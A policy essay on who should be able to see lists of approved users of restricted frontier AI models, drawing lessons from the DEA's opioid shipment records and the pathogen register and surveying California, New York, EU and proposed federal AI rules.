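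Polster avoided it by lifting the protective order for all records up to the end of 2012, according to a later order of the same court, *In re Nat'l Prescription Opiate Litig* (2019). Two distributors, AmerisourceBergen and McKesson, challenged his decision, but the Post had already published its first articles in mid-July.

### What the public learned

Drug companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, and six companies distributed 75% of them, according to KFF Health News' *America Was Saturated With 76 Billion Pain Pills For Half A Decade*. AP's *76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills* (2019) reported that most of the pills were generics and that many companies were involved besides Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which many people had treated as the main culprit. The companies said they had been supplying patients who had legitimate prescriptions.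 Some also blamed the DEA, according to PBS NewsHour's *The opioid industry fought hard to keep this database hidden*.

Lawyers for the plaintiffs later released more years of data:

| Release | Records covered | Age of the newest records |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | West Virginia pharmacies, 2007–2012 | More than three years |
| July 2019 | Whole country, 2006–2012 | Six and a half years |
| January 2020 | Whole country, 2013–2014 | Five years |
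| September 2023 | Whole country, up to 2019 | More than three and a half years |

The 2020 release added records of 24 billion pills, according to the lawyers' statement in Atascadero News' *Unearthed Data Offered by National Litigators Shows a Corporate Flooding*. This brought the nine-year total to more than 100 billion.

The Post's public version of ARCOS covered only oxycodone and hydrocodone pills sold to pharmacies and practitioners (The Washington Post, 2019). The full database included a dozen opioids, but these two drugs made up three-quarters of the pills shipped to pharmacies.

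### What publication changed

The clearest effect was that more people could investigate. Within weeks, people had downloaded the data more than 38,000 times, and The Washington Post had received over 550 messages from journalists, researchers, health workers, officials and others, according to Editor & Publisher's *The Washington Post Released the DEA’s Data on Pain Pills*. Local newspapers could report on their own areas without going to court. Hartford Business Journal's *The Washington Post’s opioid database is driving crucial coverage* links to a report that Connecticut had received 675 million pills. The Post also built free software that let researchers load the records directly into their analyses. Download counts measure interest, though, and are weak evidence of how many useful findings followed.

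Publication probably mattered less to the lawsuits. The plaintiffs already had the records through confidential disclosure, which gave them the list of defendants and evidence of what each had shipped. Polster said the data had served mainly to identify defendants and help "global settlement negotiations", according to Courthouse News.

In October 2019, three large distributors and the drug maker Teva settled with Summit and Cuyahoga counties just before trial. In 2021 the same distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle most of the remaining claims by states and local governments. Bad publicity may have made the companies more willing to settle, but they also faced thousands of claims and trials with uncertain outcomes. There is no good way to tell how much each factor mattered.

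Publishing the shipment data did not guarantee that plaintiffs would win in court either. Cabell County, whose copy of the data HD Media had requested, lost its trial against the three distributors in 2022, although an appeals court revived the case in 2025.

If the newspapers had lost their appeal, some records would still have become public as evidence in later trials. Much of the rest could have gone back to the DEA under the protective order, especially because the first trial never took place. The ruling gave the public a nearly complete record that it might otherwise have seen only in part.

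Publication cannot explain the fall in prescriptions, because almost all of the decline in shipments came before the data became public in July 2019. Shipments of the two drugs peaked at 12.8 billion pills in 2011 and had dropped below 7.1 billion by 2019, according to The Washington Post's *The opioid crisis is still very real despite fewer pain pills* (2023). The article says police crackdowns, public pressure and changes in how doctors treat pain caused the shift from pills to street drugs. Even this large drop in lawful supply did not end the crisis. KFF Health News' *From 2011 To 2019, Prescription Opioid Shipments Fell As Fatal Overdoses Rose* reported that deaths kept rising as shipments fell.

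### The 2018 rule on sharing data with suppliers

Congress had already opened part of ARCOS to the companies nine months before the newspapers published. Distributors had wanted this for years.

The DEA's customer lookup tool at first showed a wholesaler only how many competitors had supplied a customer, not how much they had sold. According to LexBlog's *DEA Gives Wholesalers Access to Some ARCOS Data But Not Quantities Purchased* (2018), the industry had also asked for the amounts. A customer buying a little from each of ten suppliers might be less worrying than one buying huge amounts from two, but wholesalers could not see those amounts in the tool.

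The SUPPORT Act, signed that October, filled the gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Records and reports of registrants*, the DEA must make two things available to manufacturers and distributors at least once a quarter:

- the number of distributors supplying each pharmacy or practitioner, listed by name and address
- the total quantity and type of opioids each one received

The DEA must do so within 30 days of the end of the quarter. Since companies have 15 days to file, the DEA has roughly two weeks to process their reports, a much faster timetable than the one for its targeting packages.

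By February 2019 a DEA tool also let suppliers see how much each competitor had sold to a customer, without the competitors' names (DEA, 2019). It covers sales to pharmacies, hospitals, doctors and others, but not to other distributors. The tool was still in use in late 2025, when NCPA's *Register for DEA's free ARCOS virtual seminar* (2025) invited pharmacists to a briefing on it.

The law also makes suppliers responsible for reviewing the information. If a supplier fails to prevent diversion, the DEA can consider whether the supplier had access to the warning signs. But the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) complained that the DEA had not explained what a supplier should do after finding a red flag, such as whether it had to investigate beyond asking the pharmacy.

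The law came before the national release, so the release cannot have caused it. The West Virginia reporting may have helped, since it had drawn Congress's attention to the distributors, but the industry was pressing for the change anyway.

This kind of sharing would suit AI developers better than publishing names. A regulator could tell a developer that two others had refused or removed an applicant, without saying which ones. The regulator would share the applicant's name only with a company that already had it.

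### Whether the feared harms happened

No one has publicly traced a robbery, ruined investigation or lost contract to the release of the data. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody seems to have looked for such harm systematically. A robber who found a pharmacy's address in the data would have no reason to say so, and the DEA might not disclose that a suspect had learned something from it. The companies argued in the appeal that it was too early to judge the commercial effects of the 2016 release.

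Old data is also a poor guide for criminals. A thief could use records from 2012 to find a pharmacy that once bought unusual amounts of oxycodone, but it might since have closed or changed its stock. A competitor would learn little about a distributor's current customers. The release of the old records is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the DEA published this month's shipments.

The companies suffered damage to their reputations, but that is different from losing trade secrets. They could not reasonably expect the law to protect them from the embarrassment of having sold so many pills. A pharmacy with an innocent explanation, such as a nearby cancer hospital, might have a better complaint, because the public would see its total without the reason for it.

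### What the delay cost

The delay made publication easier to defend. The appeals court majority noted that most drug offences have a five-year time limit for prosecution, so shipment records lose much of their value to investigators as they age. A fixed delay that applies to everyone also avoids revealing whom the regulator is investigating.

The public did not see national opioid shipment figures for 2011, the peak year, until 2019. By then people could use the figures to assign blame and study what had gone wrong, but it was too late for a local reporter to ask why a pharmacy was still receiving so many pills. Late publication works as a check on the regulator only if someone else can act on the data while it is current. Here, that was supposed to be the DEA, and from 2018 suppliers could also see some of the current data.

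An access list would age differently from the shipment data. A list of Mythos Preview users from April 2026 already describes an outdated model, so delaying publication by a year or two might be enough to protect details of what each user could do. Names would stay sensitive for longer, because a power company that had access in April probably still does, and its name would interest an attacker long after the model it used was out of date.

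## What AI laws and bills would let regulators see

The DEA had shipment records to release because the law required drug companies to report them. No AI law in force requires a developer to send anyone a list of who has access to its models. Lawmakers have concentrated on safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for assessing and limiting severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating the most advanced models that centres on these plans. A company can write in its framework that only vetted users get a certain model without naming any of them.

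The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting regulators see who has access. The European Commission can demand information it needs to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, and in some circumstances that would probably include users' names.

### California

California's governor approved *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Because the threshold is based on computing power, a smaller model that was very good at breaking into software could fall outside the law.

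Under section 22757.12(c), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Giving a model to 50 chosen partners counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The report must describe the intended uses and any general conditions on use, so the public should at least learn that access is restricted. No clause requires the developer to publish the number of users or their identities.

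Section 22757.12(d) requires a large developer to assess the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators changed it to give the office confidential summaries instead, according to the California Assembly. The summaries need not name the employees who have access to a model, and approved customers do not count as internal users.

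The confidentiality rules in California's SB 53 would suit a list of who has access to a model quite well, if the law required one. The state's Office of Emergency Services limits the risk summaries to staff who need to know, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Officials can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or other agencies after weighing trade secrets and security risks.

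Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access counts as a critical safety incident only if someone accesses the model's weights and this results in death or injury. The forum group that reached Mythos reportedly harmed nobody, so on the published facts Anthropic did not have to report the access under this clause.

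The state attorney general enforces the law and could subpoena an access list while investigating a suspected violation, but something would first have to raise suspicion. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A colleague of the forum group member who worked at an Anthropic contractor might have been well placed to raise the alarm, but the law would not have protected them.

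### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, legislators rewrote it to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to supervise large AI developers.

Large developers must file a statement with this office that identifies the company and its main owners, but the Act does not require them to name their users. The office can make rules, so it might later ask for more information, although requiring customers' names would go far beyond the duties in the Act.

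Illinois has since enacted its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states because their laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The European Union

Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, when it asks. The contents listed in Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act include the model's "methods of distribution". The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, has a form with a field for distribution channels. Mythos's developer could fill in this field with a phrase such as "through an API, to approved organisations", which would reveal that an access list exists but not who is on it.

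The names might become relevant under another part of the Code, Measure 5.1, which includes limiting API access to vetted users among its examples of ways to reduce risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. If either relies on vetting to keep a model's risks acceptable, its compliance depends partly on how well it vets users.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the required documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. It must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading information. Officials could easily justify asking for 30 complete user files to test a developer's checks. It would be much harder to justify requesting a standing copy of the whole user list, or requesting information only to find out which European firms had not been given access.

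Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must guard it against intruders, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a leak, but after an attack the Commission would no longer have the kind of years-old records that the American anthrax investigators needed.

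Members of the public can request the Commission's documents under a separate regulation on access to EU records. Officials can refuse if disclosure would harm security or commercial interests, and disclosing a list of organisations testing their own defences would probably harm both. The Commission has not announced any request for a developer's access list.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have produced four relevant texts in 2026, and none is law. The first was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would formally establish CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, within the Commerce Department, according to a section-by-section summary from Trahan's office. Developers would have to report accidents to CAISI and undergo audits by independent verification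 organisations, which are private bodies licensed by CAISI. Violations could cost $1 million each, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reported industry objections to the audits and data-sharing requirements.

Under the draft, state attorneys general could opt in to receive all the non-public information that developers supplied under its transparency, auditing and verification provisions. According to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), this would prevent the federal government from being a single point of failure. But if an auditor's papers included users' names, they could end up in 50 state offices. State records laws vary, and disclosure under a Texas law revealed a laboratory infection that federal secrecy would have concealed. Any such bill would need a federal confidentiality rule that also bound the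 states.

According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, because it doesn't require that anyone be harmed. Under that definition, Anthropic might have had to report the forum group's access to Mythos, depending on whether the definition covered misuse of a login or only theft of the weights.

In July the same two sponsors followed the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, whose stated purpose is federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. The Commerce Department would license private organisations to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate. A separate auditor would certify that the company followed the framework, according to FAI, the think tank that supported the June executive order.

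Under the bill described in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, developers could withhold sensitive material from the public but would give the regulator unredacted copies. It would also exempt assessment reports and their supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, much as section 262a(h) shields the pathogen register from public requests. PolicyRisk's summary doesn't mention a duty to supply a list of users, but if an assessor included one in the supporting materials, Commerce would receive the names without their being open to public requests.

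The July bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revision with the two other federal proposals, both from the first week of December:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.
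- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, with private verification organisations doing the assessments.

All three proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, but according to Hashim and colleagues, none requires developers to report their users. Unlike Executive Order 14409, they also don't involve officials in choosing individual users. Approving models could still lead to approving customers, because a regulator that allowed a model's release only to vetted users would presumably want to check that the developer complied.

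The SAFE AI Act would put officials physically closest to an access list, but an evaluator working inside Anthropic would not automatically have the right to open customer files. In their outline, the sponsors promised strong government oversight and due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They could settle the question of access with a clause covering records of who can use the models and how the company checked those people. Beyer said in November that they were still seeking comments on the text. They released the draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

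Schiff introduced his bill a day later, as Targeted News Service also reported. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard. He wanted them to evaluate and report risks, which could include weak vetting as well as dangerous models.

### The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers

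In January 2024, the Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and kept the records for two years after an account closed. No US agency has proposed anything closer to an official register of AI users.

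Most of these records would have stayed with the cloud companies, and the public would not have seen customers' names. Each provider would have certified its procedures for checking customers to Commerce every year, and officials could have inspected how well those procedures worked. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer to Commerce only if the customer was training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts linked to particular foreign people or countries.

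This rule would not have produced an access list for a model like Mythos, because it applied to people who rent computers to run their own software, not to customers of a hosted model. It might still have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The cloud industry would by then have had procedures for checking.

The Commerce Department took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025. The requirement to report AI training was based on that order, but the identity checks were based on an order from Trump's first term that remained in force. The proposal does not appear to have advanced since.

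Its design is still useful. The company would keep the full record, the regulator would check the procedure, and the government would receive only entries that met a stated danger test. If the same approach were applied to restricted models, OpenAI might give Commerce the names of organisations that can use the least restricted cyber models, but not the names of thousands of individuals with more limited access.

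### What the developers propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes yearly independent audits, incident reports and mandatory testing by CAISI before the release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The company wants developers to publish reports on their safeguards, redacted to protect security and trade secrets. It does not propose giving a regulator users' names.

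Two of OpenAI's proposals would still affect access lists. The first would have developers report unauthorised access to sensitive model weights. This is wider than California's rule because it would apply even if nobody was hurt, but it would miss somebody who borrowed a login. The second would give developers legal certainty when they share threat intelligence with one another. That could allow Anthropic to warn OpenAI about an applicant it had removed for misuse, even if no regulator held either company's list. Such warnings would depend on both companies choosing to share, and a mistaken one could shut an innocent researcher out of both programmes.

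In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that reuses OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) objects that the reporting scheme would let the developer write the report and also decide what to leave out of it. The yearly audit would not catch an unjustified omission because the auditor would only check whether the company had followed its own framework. Khan suggests specifying the fields in each report and how often companies must file it, appointing somebody to settle disputes over redactions, and having developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator.

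Her suggestions would also work for access lists. If each company chose its own fields, one might record every person on a testing team and another only the client's name, so a regulator could not compare the lists. But agreeing on definitions can be slow. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled what counted as a reportable incident.

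Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a framework under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests, much as aviation authorities can ground aircraft. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases harder to stop. The dispute is mainly about who can stop a release, and a regulator with that power would still need a separate right to see who was using the model.

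### Auditors who could inspect a list without taking it away

An outside auditor could check an access list on the developer's premises and report the results to the regulator without copying any names. For example, the auditor could pick 60 of a company's 2,000 approved organisations at random and compare each approval with the evidence behind it. If all 60 were sound, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the approvals were faulty. The regulator would also learn the reasons for any failures, and would not have to protect a copy of the list.

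The same audit would be unlikely to find one dangerous user. If one of the 2,000 organisations were a front for a foreign intelligence service, the auditor would have a 3% chance of picking it, and even then its paperwork might show nothing wrong. To find it, somebody would need to compare every name with intelligence that a private auditor may not be allowed to see.

The federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe don't explicitly provide for this kind of inspection, but their auditing provisions leave room for it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would check whether a company followed its published framework. If the framework promised to give a model only to vetted users, the auditor would have good reason to examine the list of those users. A company that had promised nothing about vetting could pass the audit without showing who has access.

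Auditors also need some independence from the company. In OpenAI's proposal, the developer would hire its own auditor, who might not want to lose the client. The July FRONTIER Act would give licensed verification organisations broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. A careless organisation would therefore face little risk from lawsuits, although Commerce would control its licence. Khan observes that there are only about five leading developers, so the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

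Developers may have to hire external safety auditors before Congress decides any of this. Hashim and colleagues reported that the SI Force, a White House body, has given developers until 31 December to do so.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Can anyone obtain users' names? | Who | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No reporting duty; a subpoena is possible in an investigation | Attorney general | Incident reports exempt from public-records requests; internal-use summaries confidential |
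| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No reporting duty | Nobody routinely | Developers may redact what they publish |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Probably, if needed to check compliance (Article 91) | European Commission | Article 78 protects secrets, limits requests and requires deletion |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Only if auditors collect them | CAISI; state attorneys general who opt in | Non-public, but shared with states |
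| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Only if assessors collect them | Commerce Department | July version exempts assessment materials from the Freedom of Information Act |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | No duty in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Private assessors might see them | None in the comparison |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No duty in the comparison | Government evaluators might see them | None in the comparison |
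| 2024 cloud-customer rule | Proposed, apparently abandoned | Yes, for foreign customers renting computing power | Cloud companies; Commerce for some AI training | No publication of names |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | No | Auditors might see them | Redactions for security and trade secrets |

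## Comparing the cases: who should see what

Companies keep the AI access lists, and government agencies keep the two older registers. The June 2026 lists fall in between, because officials approved the users and the developers gave them access.

| | Anthropic's Mythos | OpenAI's Daybreak | Government lists, June 2026 | Pathogen register | Drug register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets | Anthropic; US officials help with the top tier | OpenAI; Persona checks identity documents | Commerce for Mythos 5; the administration for GPT-5.6 Sol | The FBI checks people; CDC or APHIS approves them | States license doctors and pharmacies; the DEA investigates distributors |
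| Who holds the list | Anthropic | OpenAI | Government and developer | CDC and APHIS | DEA |
| Who else sees it | Probably US officials, for part of the top tier | Nobody, on the published evidence | Unknown | State health officials, for their own state | Registrants can look up a customer |
| What the public sees | Eleven launch partners; no current totals | A rough total | Rough totals | Yearly totals | Names and punishments; some sales records, years late |
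| How outsiders check it | No known check | No known check | No published criteria | Inspections, some without warning | Scheduled inspections of firms; doctors mostly after complaints |
| How access ends | Anthropic switches it off | OpenAI removes the permission | Commerce could change its list at any time | Suspension or revocation; the laboratory must secure its stock | Revocation, which can take years; rarely, immediate suspension |
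| Known failure | Outsiders got in through a contractor | A fault in verification | A shutdown for every user, then a list without reasons | Laboratories that did not report accidents | Sales data that the DEA barely used |

The failures in the last row were mostly not caused by limits on who could see the list. A regulator with a perfect copy of Anthropic's customer list would still have missed the forum group. The CDC had Texas A&M's list of approved staff while the university was failing to report an infection, and the DEA held the opioid shipment records throughout the crisis. Accident reports, checks on the evidence behind each entry, and officials who used the data they already had would have helped more than giving regulators more names.

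A list still has some proven uses. Without one, the anthrax investigators had to work out from subpoenas and scientific papers which laboratories held the strain. A list also gives the regulator somebody to inspect and allows checks on each person. Those checks stopped 18 people from getting access to pathogens in 2024.

### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with pathogens and drugs holds best for the people involved. In all three fields, many organisations have good reasons to use something dangerous, and a few of their staff might misuse it. Suppliers also have a motive not to look too closely at their customers. Masters Pharmaceutical earned money from pharmacies it doubted, just as an AI developer earns money from the customers it vets.

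AI differs most from the other cases in how access ends, because the developer can switch off an account remotely. An AI regulator therefore has less need for powers to seize or destroy anything, but a mistaken order also takes effect at once and can reach everybody. Switching off accounts no longer ends access if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Toh and Jain describe how people modify published models and upload them again, which makes it harder at each step to tell who is responsible. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, much as a thief can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample.

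*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that no binding system exists for verifying access to models, and suggests three partial precedents. The countries of the Australia Group, which tries to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons, coordinate their export controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material and inspects the sites that hold it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one country can demand an inspection in another. The US government has already applied export controls to AI models, and inspections could work for them too, but the accounting could not, because a customer of a hosted model holds nothing that an inspector could count.

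Ansari argues that arms control is a better guide for regulating training hardware than for regulating model use, because that hardware consists of a few valuable items produced at a few large facilities. Model use consists of huge numbers of small requests, so for that he prefers the rules against money laundering, which require banks to know their customers and report suspicious payments. He draws three lessons from them: identity checks can work on a large scale, officials must keep adjusting the reporting threshold, and evasion is contained only because more than 200 jurisdictions coordinate. The DEA similarly requires reports of suspicious drug orders, but for years most of those reports never reached the central database.

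Request logs can reveal much more than a count of vials. A log may show that a water company's tester spent a night looking for flaws in a bank's systems. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends audit logs, rate limits and automatic detection of unusual behaviour for people who use hazardous biological data. Request logs would also show a regulator the unrepaired flaws in a customer's systems, so permission to see the list of who has access should not include permission to read the logs.

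The older procedures are also too slow for the number of applicants and the pace of AI development. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The pathogen programme granted 4,210 personal approvals in 2024, so even 100,000 applicants would be about 24 times as many. Some laboratories waited over a year for permission to change their registration. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, so a year-long approval could arrive after a rival had matched the model.

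Finally, a university loses no business when another university learns that it works on plague, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same banks and security firms, and each would like the other's customer list. The drug register is a closer match on this point. Its wholesalers still compete, and it discloses names but restricts access to sales data.

### What others have proposed

Most published proposals concentrate on who should get access. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that because nobody can reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, a company offering biological design tools should judge the user as well as the output. A university or company would vouch for its researchers, and the tool's host would compare their results with known pathogens and watch for behaviour that did not fit the stated purpose. A vaccine researcher who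 produced sequences resembling influenza would pass a review, while a user who claimed to be studying mitochondria would face more questions about the same result.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts tools into four risk levels and proposes stricter checks for more dangerous ones. It allows weaker checks for tools used through a hosted service, because the host can monitor their use. For the riskiest tools, hosted users would need a confirmed identity and a reason for access. Anyone downloading the tool would also need a specific project, with evidence such as a grant. The scheme would admit more people to hosted tools than to downloads, which is sensible for cyber models too.

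Their main worry is that checks on institutional email addresses and publications unfairly favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a human to assess the evidence instead of an automatic check. That would cost money, and small developers already struggle to pay for vetting.

Other writers want governments to do more. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved in the companies' programmes, and propose that the White House negotiate access for them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes schemes to preserve access for cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in countries allied with America. Defenders there need the same capabilities that make a model dangerous, and sudden restrictions push them towards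 rival suppliers. Toh and Jain would have regulators run the access tiers, preferably using criteria certified by an independent body.

Most of these proposals leave open who may read the resulting list. Toh and Jain want all use of the most capable models to be traceable to an accountable party, but in their scheme the regulator audits the developer's evidence on purpose and safety, not its customers. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could keep a register of high-risk models, which is different from a register of users. They do propose that companies share some names with each other, and the effects of that are easy to underestimate.

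### What happens when companies share refusals

Suppose three companies run restricted-access programmes, and each admits 10% of malicious applicants and refuses 5% of honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, since no company has published its error rates. Suppose also that the companies make their mistakes independently and that an applicant refused by one tries the next.

A malicious applicant has a 90% chance of failing at each company, so the chance of failing at all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, and the chance of getting into at least one is 27.1%. If the first refusal applies at all three companies, the applicant gets only one try and has a 10% chance of success.

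Honest applicants fare much worse under that rule. Suppose 10,000 honest people and 20 malicious ones apply. Without sharing, all three companies would refuse only about one of the honest applicants (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 is about 1 in 10,000). If one refusal binds every company, about 500 honest applicants would be shut out everywhere, and the rule would stop three or four more attackers. That might be justified for a model that could help start a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for one that helps companies repair their software.

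Two milder rules refuse fewer honest applicants. Under the first, a refusal serves only as a warning, and the next company looks more closely. Suppose this closer look admits 5% of malicious applicants and refuses 10% of honest ones. Under the second, a refusal binds every company, but the applicant can appeal. The appeal clears nine in ten honest applicants and one in ten malicious ones.

| Rule | Malicious applicants who get in | Honest applicants shut out everywhere, per 10,000 |
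|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 27.1% | About 1 |
| A refusal is a warning | 18.8% | 5 |
| A refusal binds all, with appeal | 19% | 50 |
| A refusal binds all, no appeal | 10% | 500 |

The warning stops about as many attackers as the binding rule with appeals and shuts out far fewer honest people. These figures depend on the assumptions, including that the companies make mistakes independently. They probably don't, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to check identity. A forged passport that fooled one might fool the other, and both might reject an unusual but genuine document. The more their mistakes overlap, the less sharing changes the number of attackers stopped or honest people shut out.

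Feldman and colleagues want shared exclusion lists because a company may hesitate to remove a user who can move straight to a competitor. Their lists would cover people and institutions that a host had removed for misuse. Such a removal is better evidence against a user than a refused application, because Anthropic may refuse somebody who only sent the wrong certificate. A shared record should therefore give the reason for each entry, expire after a fixed time, and leave out refusals for missing paperwork.

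They leave appeals to each company, which would work badly with a shared list. The company turning an applicant away might not know why another had listed them, and a company that listed someone by mistake would have little reason to correct it. An applicant would need to learn of the listing, see the reason for it and be able to appeal to someone outside the company that made it. The appeal also has to be quick. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days, so an appeal that took six months would be little use to a security team.

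The companies already have a channel for such warnings. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats to their models. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, this can include potential threat actors, but the description does not mention refused applicants. Only member firms can take part, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that copied their models' answers, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported. Each company was protecting its own business. The companies would have less to gain from a fair appeals process, so a regulator would probably have to require one.

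### Objections to disclosure, and replies

The list could leak to spies or criminals. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that limiting a model to selected defenders makes those defenders valuable targets, and that the model is only as secure as the developer, its contractors and every partner. Small details can also help outsiders find a model. The forum group worked out where to find Mythos partly from information that hackers had taken from a different company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

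This is a good reason to send the regulator less. It could receive an organisation's name, the model version and the safeguards lifted, while the developer kept the stated purpose and the test reports. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, recommends similar principles for outside experts who test models: collect as little data as possible and limit how long access lasts, partly because old permissions tend to remain in place. The objection is much weaker against giving officials the names of 100 large organisations than against giving them the details of thousands of individuals.

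Companies may fear that a regulator will reveal their trade secrets. A law like section 262a(h), which protects the pathogen register, or criminal penalties for officials who leak could address most of this fear. But companies may worry more about what the regulator will do with the information. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator. Confidentiality doesn't ease that fear, and it shouldn't, because a regulator has to be able to act on what it learns.

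Privacy is a stronger objection for individuals. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Keeping the list from the public would not help, because that fear concerns the government itself. The legal limit on how the Attorney General may use names from the pathogen register is a partial answer. It would be safer still to leave individuals off routine reports and let officials ask for a name only when investigating an incident.

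Favouritism is an objection to government approval more than to disclosure. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example in which the administration secretly approves the Republican National Committee for early access before an election and refuses the Democratic one. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the June lists contained no safeguard against this. Such a decision would be harder to hide if more people saw the list. Officials who can see the names could still informally pressure a developer, so Congress or an inspector general should be able to see what officials asked for as well as who got access.

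The next objection is that regulators collect data and don't use it. The DEA is a strong example, and the only good reply I can find is that regulators should collect less and have duties to use what they do collect. The law could require the regulator to compare each new list with its intelligence within a few days, and to publish each year how many queries it raised and what came of them. De Mooy suggests consequences for a reviewing authority that stops reporting, such as a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress, and eventually the expiry of its powers. She was writing about model reviews, but the idea suits user lists equally well.

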